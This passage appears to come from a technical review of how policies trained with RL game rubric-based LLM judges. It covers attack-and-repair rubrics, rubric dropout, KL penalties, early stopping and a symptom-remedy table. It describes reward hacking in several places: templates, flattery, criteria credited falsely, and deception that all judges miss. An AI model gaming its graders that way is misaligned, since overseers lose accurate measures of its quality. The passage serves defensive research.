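Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers where the better one is known. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for rubrics made with the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. The method works well only if the attacker writes out its flawed answer. When it only described possible defects, accuracy fell to 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets the rubrics did worse than those written directly from the prompt. They suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise good answers.

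The gain in accuracy did not come from longer rubrics. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

Each successful round of attack and repair takes at least six model calls. The process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt but stops early if three in a row produce no accepted change, as happens for more than half of the prompts. All of this takes place before training, so the compute it requires doesn't grow with the length of the training run.

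Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better policies. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, and that of Qwen3-4B rose from 40.0% to 42.4%. With rubrics from the *Chasing the Tail* method, the two models reached 22.8% and 41.9%. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 such comparisons, and the best average on the hard subset of HealthBench for all three policies tested.

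These runs don't show whether the rubrics would resist exploitation during longer training. Each policy received only about 47 updates, from three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128. In the main medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge's score didn't peak until about step 240. Yang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

A policy can also exploit flawed answers that the definition of a successful attack excludes. An attack succeeds only if it gets full marks, but GRPO rewards any flawed answer that scores above the others in its group. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten and gives a dangerous dose would not count as a successful attack, yet training could still reinforce it. A repair also addresses only the defect that the attacker found, so a criterion requiring the answer to place Paris in Europe would not catch a false claim about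 its population.

### Rubrics that change during training

A policy trained on a fixed rubric has thousands of chances to find its gaps, so some developers update the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy's answers with reference answers during training and turns the differences into new criteria. In *EvoRubrics* (Ding and colleagues, 2026), the policy and a rubric writer are updated together within each training step.

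An updated rubric can cover faults that nobody listed in advance. For example, if the policy starts to bury urgent advice under long lists, a rubric writer that reads the policy's current answers can add a criterion that penalizes this.

Yang and colleagues object that such rubrics respond only to behaviour that has already appeared, and that they make rubric writing part of the training run, which adds model calls to every training step. The training score also becomes harder to interpret, because a drop may only mean that the rubric has become stricter. The rubric writer may also overlook the same faults each time. Attacking the rubric beforehand and updating it later would complement each other, since the attacks can close gaps before the policy finds them and the updates can close those the attacker missed.

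### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric dropout makes the target less predictable without requiring new criteria. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria for each prompt, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge still scores each response against the whole rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra grading and developers can still log the full score.

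All the answers in a GRPO group have to lose the same criteria. To see why, take the chest-pain rubric, with the false-claim criterion reworded as "makes no false claim" and worth +4. Answer A makes no false claim but doesn't ask about the symptom, while answer B asks about the symptom but makes a false claim. If each answer lost its own random criterion, two identical copies of A could score 1.00 and 0.70, and training would reward one and penalise the other for the same text. With a shared choice, the scores remain comparable:

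| Criterion left out | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| When to call an ambulance (5) | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Asks about the symptom (3) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Plain language (2) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Makes no false claim (4) | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A wins in three out of four cases, so training still favours it overall. But whenever the last criterion is missing, training favours the answer with the false claim. The study suggests exempting some criteria from dropout but does not test this.

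Randomly dropping criteria multiplies every answer's average lead over its group by the same constant, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise, especially when the lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 0 or 4, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The model should therefore learn more slowly from answers whose lead depends on a single criterion, such as a template that only looks well organised.

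The study offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. There is reason to doubt it, because a template that works on thousands of prompts still earns its point about half the time, which gives the policy many chances to learn it.

The table shows the reference judge's average score late in training, on the hard subset of HealthBench for medicine and on ResearchQA for science.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
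|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains from dropout were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The 3-point gain is doubtful because a second run of the 4-billion-parameter policy with the same settings averaged 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The gains in science are more convincing, since dropout helped at all three sizes and by larger amounts.

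Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the largest science runs, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. At step 600 with 50% dropout, about 35% of all science criteria were still credited by the training judge but rejected by the reference judge, compared with 43% without dropout.

Removing about 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the late score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight instead to criteria on which the answers differ lowered it to 27.0. These criteria provide the signal GRPO learns from, but they may also be the ones the policy is learning to game.

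### Leaving out duplicates together

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time.

One of the study's examples shows how repetitive a training rubric can be. A user asks at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Several of the rubric's sixteen criteria cover the same age range in different words. Others require a separate section on the upper age limit and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, even though the answer is also supposed to be brief and direct.

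Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout for every policy size and both subjects, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy and uses the weaker of the two ordinary runs. In the earlier pair of runs, block dropout did 1.1 points worse. The other gains are small for single runs, although all are positive. The method requires one extra pass to group the criteria before training. It also depends on a similarity threshold, and the study did not test how much the choice of threshold matters.

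### Limiting how far training goes

If a grader can't be fixed, a developer can use it more sparingly. The traditional way is a KL penalty, but the evidence for it is poor. Gao and colleagues found that it added little beyond what stopping training early would achieve. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tried four penalty strengths, and none prevented the standard judge's scores from falling. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with the penalty scored lower than one trained without it.

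The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* suggests a reason. Under its assumptions, how far the policy moves from its starting point depends only on β. With β = 0.1, the KL divergence is 1.3 for all three graders in the earlier table, whether the resulting quality is 0.90 or 0.60. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not determine whether it moves toward better answers. A stronger penalty raises quality when the grader is wrong about the best answers, from 0.52 with β = 0.02 to 0.63 with β = 0.2, but lowers it when the grader is right.

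Current runs often use a penalty too weak to limit the policy much. Yang and colleagues and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) both set β to 0.001. At that value, if training makes each token of a 500-token answer 22% more likely, the penalty reduces the answer's reward by only about a tenth of a point.

Early stopping has better support than dropout. In *Rubric Dropout*, the largest medical policy peaked at 31.2 without dropout, while the best dropout setting averaged 30.1 late in training. In science, the peak without dropout was 67.5 and the best late average with dropout was 57.4, a gap that noise is unlikely to explain. Peaks were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly helps when training runs too long. Stopping on time requires an independent measure of quality.

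A third option is to mix in tasks that a checker can grade, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. A policy that degenerates into empty phrases or refusals would lose its reward on every mathematics problem. But a policy that flatters patients can still earn full reward on mathematics, so the checked tasks provide little protection against tricks that appear only in open-ended answers. Moonshot did not compare Kimi K2 with a version trained without such tasks, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

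Tasks with checkable instructions can also be gamed, so these instructions need the same scrutiny as rubrics before a developer relies on them to prevent reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares ordinary training on checkable instructions with its own method, CALIF. In 1,500 comparisons across five model configurations, CALIF's answers won 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

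### Choosing a first remedy

The table suggests where to start. Several faults can produce the same symptom, so a developer should read some answers before choosing.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First remedy | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or very short answers get full marks | The judge accepts answers without content | Retrain the judge on such answers, labelled wrong | Tricks unlike the added examples |
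| The training judge's score rises while a reference judge's score falls | The judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet | Return to the best checkpoint, then use a stronger or retrained judge | Errors that both judges share |
| Judges prefer the trained policy only when they see the rubric | The rubric omits important faults | Attack and repair the rubric, and reward the share of sentences that are correct and necessary | Faults that neither the attacker nor the judge notices |
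| The same phrase or layout appears in most answers | A bias or generic criterion pays on every prompt | Penalise the pattern, with a program if possible, and try rubric dropout | A similar trick with different wording |
| Good and excellent answers get the same score | The rubric is too easy | Add criteria by comparing excellent answers | Longer answers, and a later decline |
| Every judge approves, but readers find deception | The judges share a weakness | Stop the run and have people grade a sample before changing the judge | Deception that people also miss |
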